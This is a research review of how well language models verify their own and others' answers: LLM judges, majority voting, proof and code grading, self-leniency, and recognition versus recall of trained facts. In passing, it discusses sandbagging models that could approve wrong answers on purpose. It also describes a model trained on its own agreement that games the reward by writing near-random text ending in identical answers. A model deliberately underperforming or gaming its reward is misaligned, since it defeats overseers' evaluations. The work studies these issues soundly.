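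As problems got harder, the judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no steady trend. Case studies suggest that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, so on a hard problem a judge may reject a correct solution because the judge's own answer is wrong.

In one case, Bob and Alice each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. How likely is it that the two bags end up with the same contents? When Bob picks, his bag holds six balls, two of which match, and moving either of the matching pair will do, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from September 2024, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as judge, claimed that Bob had to return the one ball Alice had given him, put the probability at 1/5 and marked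 the solution wrong. (Even on that mistaken premise the probability would be 1/6.)

The same tendency explains why balanced accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing on hard logic questions with only a few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the writer is also wrong, both choose from the same two wrong options and agree half the time, so the judge rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is 25%.

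On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy first rose with the judge's own problem-solving ability, then levelled off near 65%. The know-or-guess calculation converts 65% to 30%, which is no higher than the top of the 10–30% solving range. The better judges presumably also solved more of these problems than the average model. If so, the hard problems showed no gap, and may have shown a reverse one. One would expect this if checking mostly consisted of solving the problem again.

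Verifiers sometimes rejected far fewer wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B (April 2025). The researchers compared only problems that every writer got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain the drop. In their case studies, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently, so their solutions contained no obvious errors.

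That difference determines whether filtering is useful. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct and a judge accepts 95% of those. Accuracy among the solutions it keeps is 75% if it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, but only 53% if it rejects 17%. Zhou's judges often checked models weaker than themselves. A strong model checking its own work has a harder task, because its errors are the hardest to detect and models also tend to accept their own errors too readily.

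All these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and most wrote only brief reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as reasoning models, which reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other judges, these two caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones. But they too accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, and rejected fewer wrong ones as the models that wrote the solutions got stronger.

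### Majority voting

A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers is in effect taking a vote between two attempts. Majority voting does the same with many attempts, and it works best when the wrong answers differ from one another.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from September 2024, without supplying correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training program rewarded only those that ended in the most common answer. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on competition problems outside its training set. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a copy trained on the correct answers.

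That is much more hidden capability than Song's models revealed with their gain of a few points. The votes could only reinforce answers that the model was already giving, so much of the improvement probably came from giving them more reliably. Some of it may again have come from formatting, since the program counted only answers that it could extract.

With the third training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to earn the full reward by always producing answers that agreed with each other, and it ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. When a model is trained on its own agreement, that agreement is no longer evidence that its answers are correct.

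Wrong answers can also tend to be the same without any such training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights. The models answered 1,171 problems eight times each in both settings. Althoubi measured the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives five wrong answers and four of them agree, 6 of the 10 pairs match, and the score is 0.6.

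On MATH-500, reasoning raised this score from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. It rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, so the two settings could have been failing on different problems, but the result held in nine out of nine comparisons limited to problems that both settings got wrong at least twice. (The tenth had too few such problems.)

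This should make voting less useful, but the overall effect was small. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct, from 37% to 14%, so the spread of wrong answers mattered on fewer problems. On MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the accuracy still available, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Althoubi then gave more weight to the answers in which a model seemed more confident, judging by signals such as the probability it gave to the answer or the length of its working. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. If these signals do carry extra information about which answers are right, weighting votes by them did not bring it out. (Using them to discard answers might do better, which the study did not test.)

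The study also found that switching reasoning on makes a model repeat the same mistake more often, even though nobody had given the models tested a reason to underperform. Repeating a wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is choosing to give it, even if the model has solved similar problems.

### Training models to verify

Models may verify poorly because they have not been trained to verify. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Qwen2.5 models from 2024, which have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy of each model for 1,000 steps to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained another copy for 1,000 steps only to judge its own solutions, rewarding correct verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then had the models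 judge a different model's solutions and solve problems from six benchmarks.

| Model | Verdicts correct, before training | After training to solve | After training to verify | Problems solved, after training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

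Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify teaches a model to solve problems, but not the reverse. Only the two smaller models support the claim that learning to solve doesn't teach verification. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points in verification from training to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 it gained from training to verify. The researchers tested nothing larger, so the asymmetry may be limited to small models.

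Training Chen's models to verify solutions also made them better at solving problems, which is more surprising after the experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, where Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize valid cycles almost perfectly and it still couldn't write one. The results probably differ because of how the models judged. Razin's model gave a score without any working, while Chen's models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. If Chen's models judged as Zhou's did, by solving the problem and comparing answers, then practice at judging was also practice at solving. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models getting better at catching their mistakes as they worked. To test this, they gave models half-finished solutions with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and the one trained to verify recovered considerably more often than the others. It also solved problems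 with fewer tokens, with the 7-billion-parameter model using about a quarter as many as its counterpart.

Both kinds of training used the true answers, so the improvement doesn't come purely from ability the model already had. The experiment still shows that the model's verdicts were of little use before training. When the researchers added the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts to a majority vote, accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less on three benchmarks and fell by 3.6 points on a fourth. After the model was trained to verify, adding its verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 points on a set of olympiad problems. The largest reported gain was 3.4 points on the 2025 AIME competition, which amounts to one more problem out of 30.

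### Grading proofs

The tests so far grade a solution by its final answer, and recent models are too good at these problems for the tests to show much. Frontier models have won gold medals in mathematics competitions, as Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* Whole proofs are also harder to judge, because a valid proof may take a completely different route from the judge's own, so the judge can't just solve the problem and compare answers.

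Naik and colleagues collected olympiad proofs written by models and graded by human experts. They then had GPT-5.2 (December 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and four smaller open models judge the proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, one of the open models, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small given how much the models differ in size, and it arose mostly because the smaller models accepted more flawed proofs. These models either repeated the flawed step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument without noticing that the proof lacked it.

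The researchers then asked whether the smaller models could not detect these errors or just weren't checking for them. They had a coding agent, Claude Code, write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of a set of 12 prompts led the model to the right error. The strictest single prompt did so for 108.

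So this model could find errors that ordinary prompts didn't bring out, and nothing suggests that it was deliberately underperforming. But "at least one of 12 prompts" is like coverage in sampling, since somebody still has to know which of the 12 objections is right. Some of these prompts also rejected more than a third of correct proofs. For practical use, the researchers built a less strict set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three sets of proofs, level with the frontier models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) likewise found that the best cheap open models agreed with human pass/fail grades as well as frontier models did, at 1–10% of the cost.

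Judges do worse on university mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models available by July 2026 as both writers and judges of proofs. The models wrote proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. They also judged 888 proofs by various models, which mathematicians with PhD-level training had already checked step by step.

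| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Doctoral-level problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 72% |
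| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved far more than GPT-OSS-120B but was no better at judging proofs. If we convert balanced accuracy as before, each model could reliably judge about a third of the proofs. That is more than GPT-OSS-120B could prove at either level, and less than Claude Opus 4.8 could. GPT-OSS-120B therefore appears to have a generator–verifier gap and Claude Opus 4.8 a reverse gap, although their verification scores are nearly the same. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy of 76% converts to 52%, which is between its two scores for writing proofs.

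These comparisons are rough, because Kong and colleagues left out proofs that were trivial to judge, which makes the judges look worse than they would on an ordinary selection, and because they graded the models' proofs with an automatic verifier they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. Still, the figures don't support the idea that strong models can recognize much more advanced mathematics than they can produce.

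A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only 55% when it was required to identify the actual flaw. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete diagnosis, so they are weak evidence that it had recognized the error.

Many systems for solving competition problems use the same model to write proofs and grade them. The usual reason is that grading a proof seems easier than finding one. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (February 2026) accepts this reason but argues that it only justifies trusting the model to judge a proof correct or incorrect. A grader that can't solve the problem may notice a flaw in a proof without knowing whether the flaw can be fixed in one line or makes the whole approach unworkable. Its scores are then a poor guide to whether the next draft is closer to a correct proof.

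*QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges grading university-level proofs favoured those from their own model family, but this bias, the usual worry about self-grading, was small compared with their tendency to give all proofs high grades. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) also found general leniency to be the main failure. In one case, a model graded the same proof 16 times and gave it 7 out of 7 every time, while the human grade was 5, so more sampling or voting could not correct the error.

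The study addressed this by having the model argue for different grades and letting an algorithm choose between them. In at least one case, though, the algorithm matched the human grade only because its tie-breaking rule happened to favour the stricter option. The grade improved even though the model had not become better at recognizing the flaw.

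## Tests on code, and why models misjudge their own answers

### Running a program and reading it

A computer can check a program by running it, but it can't run a proof written in ordinary language. Code benchmarks supply tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and count a program as correct if it passes all of them. A model can also judge a program by reading it. Researchers call both methods verification, but only reading shows whether the model itself can recognize a correct program.

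Suppose a model with a pass rate of 5% makes 100 attempts. At least one is almost certain to be correct, and complete tests will find it, so accuracy rises from 5% to 99%. This rise doesn't measure the model's generator–verifier gap, because the model hasn't recognized the correct program. Whoever wrote the tests worked out what the outputs should be, so the tests are a partial reference answer. The rise would be just as large if the model's own verdicts were random. It does reflect search difficulty, since the model could produce a correct program within 100 attempts.

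Tests can also be incomplete. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site for programming interviews. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

If a set of tests lets through 5% of wrong programs, a model that writes a correct program 5% of the time will appear to do so almost 10% of the time, and only about half of the programs that pass will be correct. If the model then rejects one of the wrong programs that passed, the benchmark will count that correct verdict as a mistake. Weak tests can therefore make a model look better at writing programs, and worse at judging them, than it is.

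### Plausible but wrong programs

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, studied how well models understand wrong programs that look right. They sampled up to 200 programs per problem from three families of open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) and kept the wrong ones that passed a weak check. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, a wrong program had to pass more than 10% of an enlarged set of tests. On LeetCode problems, it had to return a wrong answer rather than crash or time out. On ODEX, a set of tasks that use Python libraries, it only had to be short and syntactically valid.

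The researchers call these programs counterfeits. For each problem they mixed five counterfeits with five correct programs, so guessing would score 50%, and asked models to reason about each program before judging it. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored only about 60% on HumanEval and ODEX, mainly because they accepted too many counterfeits. GPT-4 scored about 80% and was not biased towards accepting programs.

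The know-or-guess calculation converts 60% to 20%. On the HumanEval problems in the test, CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote correct programs 42% and 45% of the time, so both appear to have had a reverse gap. The filter accounts for some of this gap because it removed the obviously broken programs, which the judges would have found easiest to reject.

Gu and colleagues then gave the models a program and an input, without the problem statement, and asked what the program would output. The models did much worse when a counterfeit's output was wrong than when the program was correct. They often gave the output of a correct program instead, and some gave it more often than the real output. One program for checking brackets began by returning "False" if its input contained a closing bracket. The input was a matched pair, so the program returned "False". GPT-4 decided that the rule did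 not apply because the closing bracket came after an opening one, an exception that a sensible bracket checker would make but this program did not.

In the last experiment, the researchers told the models that a program had failed and asked them to explain the fault and fix it. For most problems, the models were less likely to succeed this way than by ignoring the program and writing a new one. The best result was DeepSeek-Coder 33B's on HumanEval, where repair beat starting again on 35 of 81 problems. The models had failed to notice the errors themselves, and they usually couldn't make good use of the correct verdict when the researchers supplied it.

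*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that later models that reason at length before answering judge code much better than others, and that one of them, Qwen3-8B, beat some judges several times its size. Models that didn't reason this way, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60% where guessing would score 50%. The programs differ from those in the 2024 study, so this doesn't mean that Claude 3.5 was a worse judge than GPT-4. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4 on another set of functions and found that it accepted only 46% of correct Python programs and misjudged 35% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

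Models have also become much better at predicting what programs do. In *TREAT* (2025), even Claude Sonnet 4, which did comparatively poorly, scored 87.8% at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. But in *CoRE* (2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues found that eight frontier models sometimes gave the right output after getting intermediate steps wrong. The models' accuracy also varied substantially between programs that did the same thing in different ways. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) still found gaps in such predictions across 400 cases.

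Self-correction without running the code also remains unreliable. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) had models revise programs they seemed uncertain about. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six configurations.

### Rejecting correct programs

The weaker models in the 2024 study accepted too much, but models can also reject too much. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to say, without running the programs, whether each one met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was "no". The table gives the results on HumanEval.

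| Model | Correct programs rejected, yes/no only | Correct programs rejected, longest prompt | Buggy programs accepted, yes/no only | Buggy programs accepted, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

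With the longest prompt, the models caught a few more bugs, but all five rejected more correct programs. Balanced accuracy fell for every model, by about 3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22 for GPT-4o. On MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and 87.9% with the longest. Longer prompts did not always increase rejections of correct programs. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation alone made it reject fewer correct HumanEval programs, but also accept twice as many buggy ones.

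Reasoning usually helps a judge, but in these prompts the verdict came before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't inform it. When Gu and colleagues had the models reason first, most of their judges became slightly more accurate. Jin and Chen's longer prompts probably made the judges worse by suggesting that there was something to find.

When the models rejected correct programs, they mostly objected to what the programs did, not to their style. In 48% of 4,190 such explanations, the models alleged a general logic error. In another 14% they added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13% they alleged a mistake at the edge of a range, and in 12% they misread the task. Some rejections may be defensible, because a task description can allow several readings and the reference program follows only one of them.

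Explanations did not always match the verdicts either. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for contradictions. When GPT-4o's own verdicts and explanations conflicted, it had nearly always rejected a program that its explanation supported. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually did the opposite, accepting a program while describing defects in it. In an earlier example of this from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4 noticed that a program ignored capital letters, assumed this wouldn't matter, and marked the program correct, although the program failed one of the examples in the task. Anyone looking for signs that a model knows about an error should therefore read its reasoning as well as its verdict.

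GPT-4o sometimes correctly rejected a program without finding the bug. Its explanations for rejecting buggy HumanEval programs identified the right type of bug only 59% of the time. They matched the symptom 98% of the time, but that figure is not very impressive because a description such as "gives incorrect output" fits most bugs.

Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running the model's proposed correction alongside the original program. They overturned a rejection if both programs passed the tests and behaved the same way, since the correction had then changed nothing important, or if only the original passed. With the longest prompt, the average share of correct HumanEval programs that the models rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the procedure ran the benchmark's own tests, which account for most of the improvement, and the models had not become better at reading code.

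### Tests written by models

A model that can run code could try to avoid these problems by writing and running its own tests, but it would still have to decide which inputs to try and what the right outputs are.

Ma and colleagues had open DeepSeek and Qwen models write tests for 1,840 competition problems. They checked the tests against wrong programs that people had submitted to competition websites, an average of 37 per problem. On problems from one of these sites, AtCoder, 50 model-written tests caught all the known wrong programs for only 11% of the problems. When the models wrote only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, this rose only to 23%, so many of the failures came from the choice of inputs and not only from wrong expected outputs.

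The models' own programs did substantially better on model-written tests than on AtCoder's official ones. Tests built mainly from model-generated data also missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. The models' error patterns clustered closely together, while human error patterns were widely scattered. The researchers conclude that models write tests for the kinds of mistakes models make and overlook others.

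This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully establish it. The human bugs may have been subtler, and a model's programs would also do well on its own tests if those tests were easy for any program to pass.

Writing more tests helps less than one might expect, because tests by the same author tend to catch the same bugs. Ma and colleagues estimate that as the number of tests grows, the chance of catching a bug approaches

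1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ),

where *p* is the average chance that one test catches it and ρ is the correlation between tests. Suppose *p* is 10%. Fifty independent tests would catch the bug 99.5% of the time. But if the correlation is 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests would catch it only about 65% of the time.

The researchers got better tests by giving a model both correct and incorrect programs written by people. These tests caught 91% of the wrong programs, but they caught every known wrong program for only a third of the problems. The improvement came from outside information about how people solve the problems and the mistakes they make, so it is not evidence that the model already had information about those mistakes.

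### How an error hides from its author

Suppose a task asks for every second item in a list. The author means the second, fourth and sixth items, but a model takes it to mean the first, third and fifth, and writes a program that returns those. When the model reads the program back, the same misunderstanding makes the program look correct. If the model writes tests, they will check for the same wrong outputs, and the program will pass.

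This can produce a large reverse gap. Suppose a model solves seven tasks out of ten, misreads the other three the same way when writing and when checking, and so approves all ten of its programs. Its pass rate is 70%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. The same model might easily reject another model's mistakes if they came from different misunderstandings, so a low score on its own answers doesn't show that it can't judge programs in general.

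A reverse gap can also arise when a wrong answer misleads a judge that would otherwise have understood the question. One task in the 2024 study asked whether every opening bracket in a string had a corresponding closing bracket. GPT-3.5 approved a program that only counted the brackets of each kind and compared the totals. But when asked to write the program itself, GPT-3.5 correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one. Perhaps the plausible program misled it about the task. This is a small case of hidden capability, since the model could interpret the task correctly but didn't when judging.

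*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, was an early statement of the idea that models can create what they don't understand. Gu and colleagues cite it and suspect that their own findings also hold outside code.

If a model's errors come from its own misunderstandings, it should accept its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Gu and colleagues found no evidence of this. A model's own counterfeits were about as hard for it to judge as those of other models. This may be because the models shared many misunderstandings, as Ma's clusters of errors also suggest. Any difference may also have been hard to detect because most of the judges were barely better than chance.

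### Leniency toward one's own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran a much larger test of this with questions about medical images. They used six fairly small open models and five sets of questions. Some questions asked which organ an image showed or where an abnormality was. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

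That figure alone doesn't show favouritism, because a lenient judge would accept most wrong answers from any model. The researchers therefore had all six models judge all 20,394 of the group's wrong answers, which produced 122,364 verdicts. Each judge saw the same prompt in a new conversation, with nothing to show which model had written the answer.

Some models are more lenient than others, and some write more convincing wrong answers. To separate these effects from favouritism, the researchers fitted a model of roughly this form:

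ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = judge + author + dataset + *s*.

Here *P* is the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and *s* applies only when the judge is also the author. The full model also adjusts for differences between individual questions and answers. The odds ratio exp(*s*) is the odds that a judge accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's. If a model would accept another model's wrong answer half the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept its own 70% of the time, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means 90%.

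The researchers also tested whether the models preferred their own answers whether or not they were correct. They used 1,200 new verdict questions, half about correct answers and half about wrong ones, and measured how much more often each model accepted its own answers than others'. The last column of the table shows how much larger this preference was for wrong answers than for correct ones.

| Model | Odds ratio for its own wrong answers (95% interval) | Extra preference when wrong, in points (95% interval) |
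|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37 to 9.87) | −1.0 (−14.4 to 12.4) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68 to 6.19) | 26.0 (11.3 to 40.7) |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63 to 5.25) | 10.0 (3.5 to 16.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81 to 3.58) | 0.8 (−12.7 to 14.3) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11 to 2.67) | −7.1 (−21.1 to 6.9) |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06 to 2.62) | 13.9 (3.3 to 24.5) |

All six models clearly favoured their own wrong answers. On average, they favoured their wrong answers 7 points more than their correct ones, but only three models clearly showed this difference. MedGemma had by far the highest odds ratio, yet it favoured its correct answers just as much as its wrong ones. Its leniency could therefore be a general preference for answers like its own.

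Shared blind spots and a familiar style of answer are both possible causes, but Jin and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. To test whether seeing the wrong answer misled the models, they asked them the questions again without it. Of 1,503 questions the models had got wrong, they answered only 8% correctly the second time and gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, on 76%. So for most of these errors, the models did not need to see their earlier answer to make the mistake again.

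The models' average balanced accuracy on their own answers was about 55.5%, which the know-or-guess calculation converts to 11%. They had answered about 41% of the questions correctly, so this also looks like a large reverse gap. Guessing inflates the 41%, because some questions had yes/no answers. Medical images may also be an unusually hard case, since five of the models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on ordinary images.

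The researchers then tried a more specific check. The model answered the question again, and a further step identified a visible detail that would distinguish the new answer from the original. The model looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and the result determined which answer to keep. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to about 40%, and balanced accuracy rose to 61%. But the share of correct answers accepted also fell, from 84% to about 62%, so much of the change came from the models being stricter with all answers. The modest rise in balanced accuracy still suggests that the models could see some details they hadn't used in their ordinary verdicts.

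### What a verdict says about hidden capability

If a model approves its own wrong answer, the approval isn't evidence that it knew the answer was wrong. It may have made the same mistake twice, as the models usually did with the medical images. Approval doesn't rule out hidden capability either, because a sandbagging model could approve its wrong answer on purpose, and a model that missed an error might find it if asked a more specific question.

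GPT-4o rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval programs with Jin and Chen's longest prompt, even though it hadn't written them and nobody had given it a reason to conceal anything. A judge that strict will reject many of its own correct answers too. Strictness could therefore explain why a model writes a correct answer and then rejects it, though this may look more suspicious because the model could evidently produce the answer.

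Rejecting a wrong answer is better evidence of unused knowledge, but only if the model usually accepts correct ones. With the yes/no prompt, GPT-4o was 3.7 times as likely to reject a buggy HumanEval program as a correct one. With the longest prompt, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a rejection was much weaker evidence of a bug. GPT-4o had not written these programs, and the medical study suggests that a model would reject its own errors less often. Internal states may help identify which verdicts to trust, but the evidence is mixed. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found that a probe beat the model's stated probabilities for Qwen3-Coder but not consistently for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

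Even a reliable rejection doesn't mean that the model could correct the answer, as the attempts to repair counterfeits showed.

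## Training experiments on facts: recognition before recall

Answering a question about an isolated fact takes almost no computation, so a gap on factual questions has to come from how the model learned the fact or how it retrieves it. Researchers can study the learning directly by teaching models facts that no model has seen before.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall a former classmate's name may pick it out of a list immediately. The list helps by supplying the name, but many psychologists also think that recall and recognition use partly different mechanisms. A vague sense of familiarity can be enough to recognize a name but not to produce it, and it can also lead someone to pick the wrong name, such as that of the classmate's brother. People often predict that they would recognize an answer they can't recall,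 which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compare this with language models that recognize answers they can't produce, though they don't claim that the models' memories work like human ones.

### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. For each fact, they prepared ten sentences that state it in different words. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2.

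The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to name the cure for the disease and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They phrased each judgment question in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model couldn't score well by always agreeing.

Verification improved before generation in all eight models. For a while, a model could judge the facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. With more training, generation usually caught up, and it did so faster in the larger models. The smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training. The model's error in predicting the text, which is the usual measure of training progress, could fall steadily throughout, so a developer watching it would not have seen the gap open or close.

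Davidson and colleagues conclude that each ability has its own exposure threshold, the amount of training on a fact that a model needs before the ability appears. The threshold is lower for verification.

The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge the invented facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on these facts. A model can therefore still recognize a fact that it can no longer produce. This is a kind of hidden capability, but it results from ordinary forgetting.

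The design of the tests may exaggerate the gap. The false claims that the researchers describe paired an invented answer with a real subject, such as the invented drug Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could reject that claim because it knows how doctors treat malaria, and accept the true claim because two strange names seemed to belong together. It would not need to have learned which invented drug goes with which invented disease. Pairing Hoibalbali with a second invented disease would have been a harder test, but the researchers avoided this because they thought the question would have no clear answer. A vague association between names might also survive later training better than the exact word "Hoibalbali", so models that still recognized the fact may have kept only part of it.

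The training also presented every sentence as a message from a user, so the models never practised stating the facts themselves. This may not matter much, because training the models to state each fact in reply to a question didn't work well either. The researchers acknowledge a broader limit. They added the facts to finished models using short, clear sentences, whereas models learn most facts earlier, from much messier text.

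### Superseded answers

In the last training experiment, once a model had learned a fact, the researchers replaced the answer in all ten sentences with a new one and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one.

This is unsurprising, because the new sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was wrong. Ordinary text often omits this too. An article about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one has left, and older articles still name her as chief executive.

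A model that accepts outdated answers can also appear to have hidden knowledge when it doesn't. Suppose a benchmark's answer key still lists a company's previous chief executive. A model that names the new one is marked wrong. If it then accepts the old name, it is marked right. The model would seem to have recognized an answer it failed to give, when it actually gave the right answer and then wrongly accepted an outdated one.

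Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song held a certain position in a given week. Some false claims named a song that had held that position in a nearby week, and others named a random song from the top ten. The odds that GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would reject a false claim were about 40% lower when the song came from a nearby week. The effect was greatest for songs only one week away.

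The researchers interpret this as old facts persisting beside new ones. It could also mean that the models remember roughly when a song was at number three but not the exact week. Gemini 3 Flash confused songs from later weeks about as much as songs from earlier ones, which fits poor memory for dates at least as well as it fits the researchers' interpretation. GPT 5.4 made more of these mistakes with songs from earlier weeks, as one would expect if old facts persist.

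### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a particular fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore chose three kinds of fact that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, final scores of NBA games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and older events generally have less coverage online. To make false claims, the researchers changed an index value by up to 2%, a score by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

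The results showed the same three stages as the training experiments. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor judge the answer. With somewhat more coverage, they could judge it but often couldn't produce it, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. The models reached the last stage at earlier dates for share prices than for basketball, and didn't fully reach it for lottery numbers from any year.

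The averages over all three datasets are much weaker evidence of a gap. By the know-or-guess calculation, a model that knows a share *k* of the facts will show a raw gap of (1 − *k*)/2 even if it recognizes only the facts it can produce. The table compares this prediction with the gaps Davidson and colleagues measured.

| Model | Answers produced correctly | Measured raw gap (points) | Gap expected from guessing alone (points) |
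|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 31 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 28 | 27.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 33 | 35 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39 | 50 |

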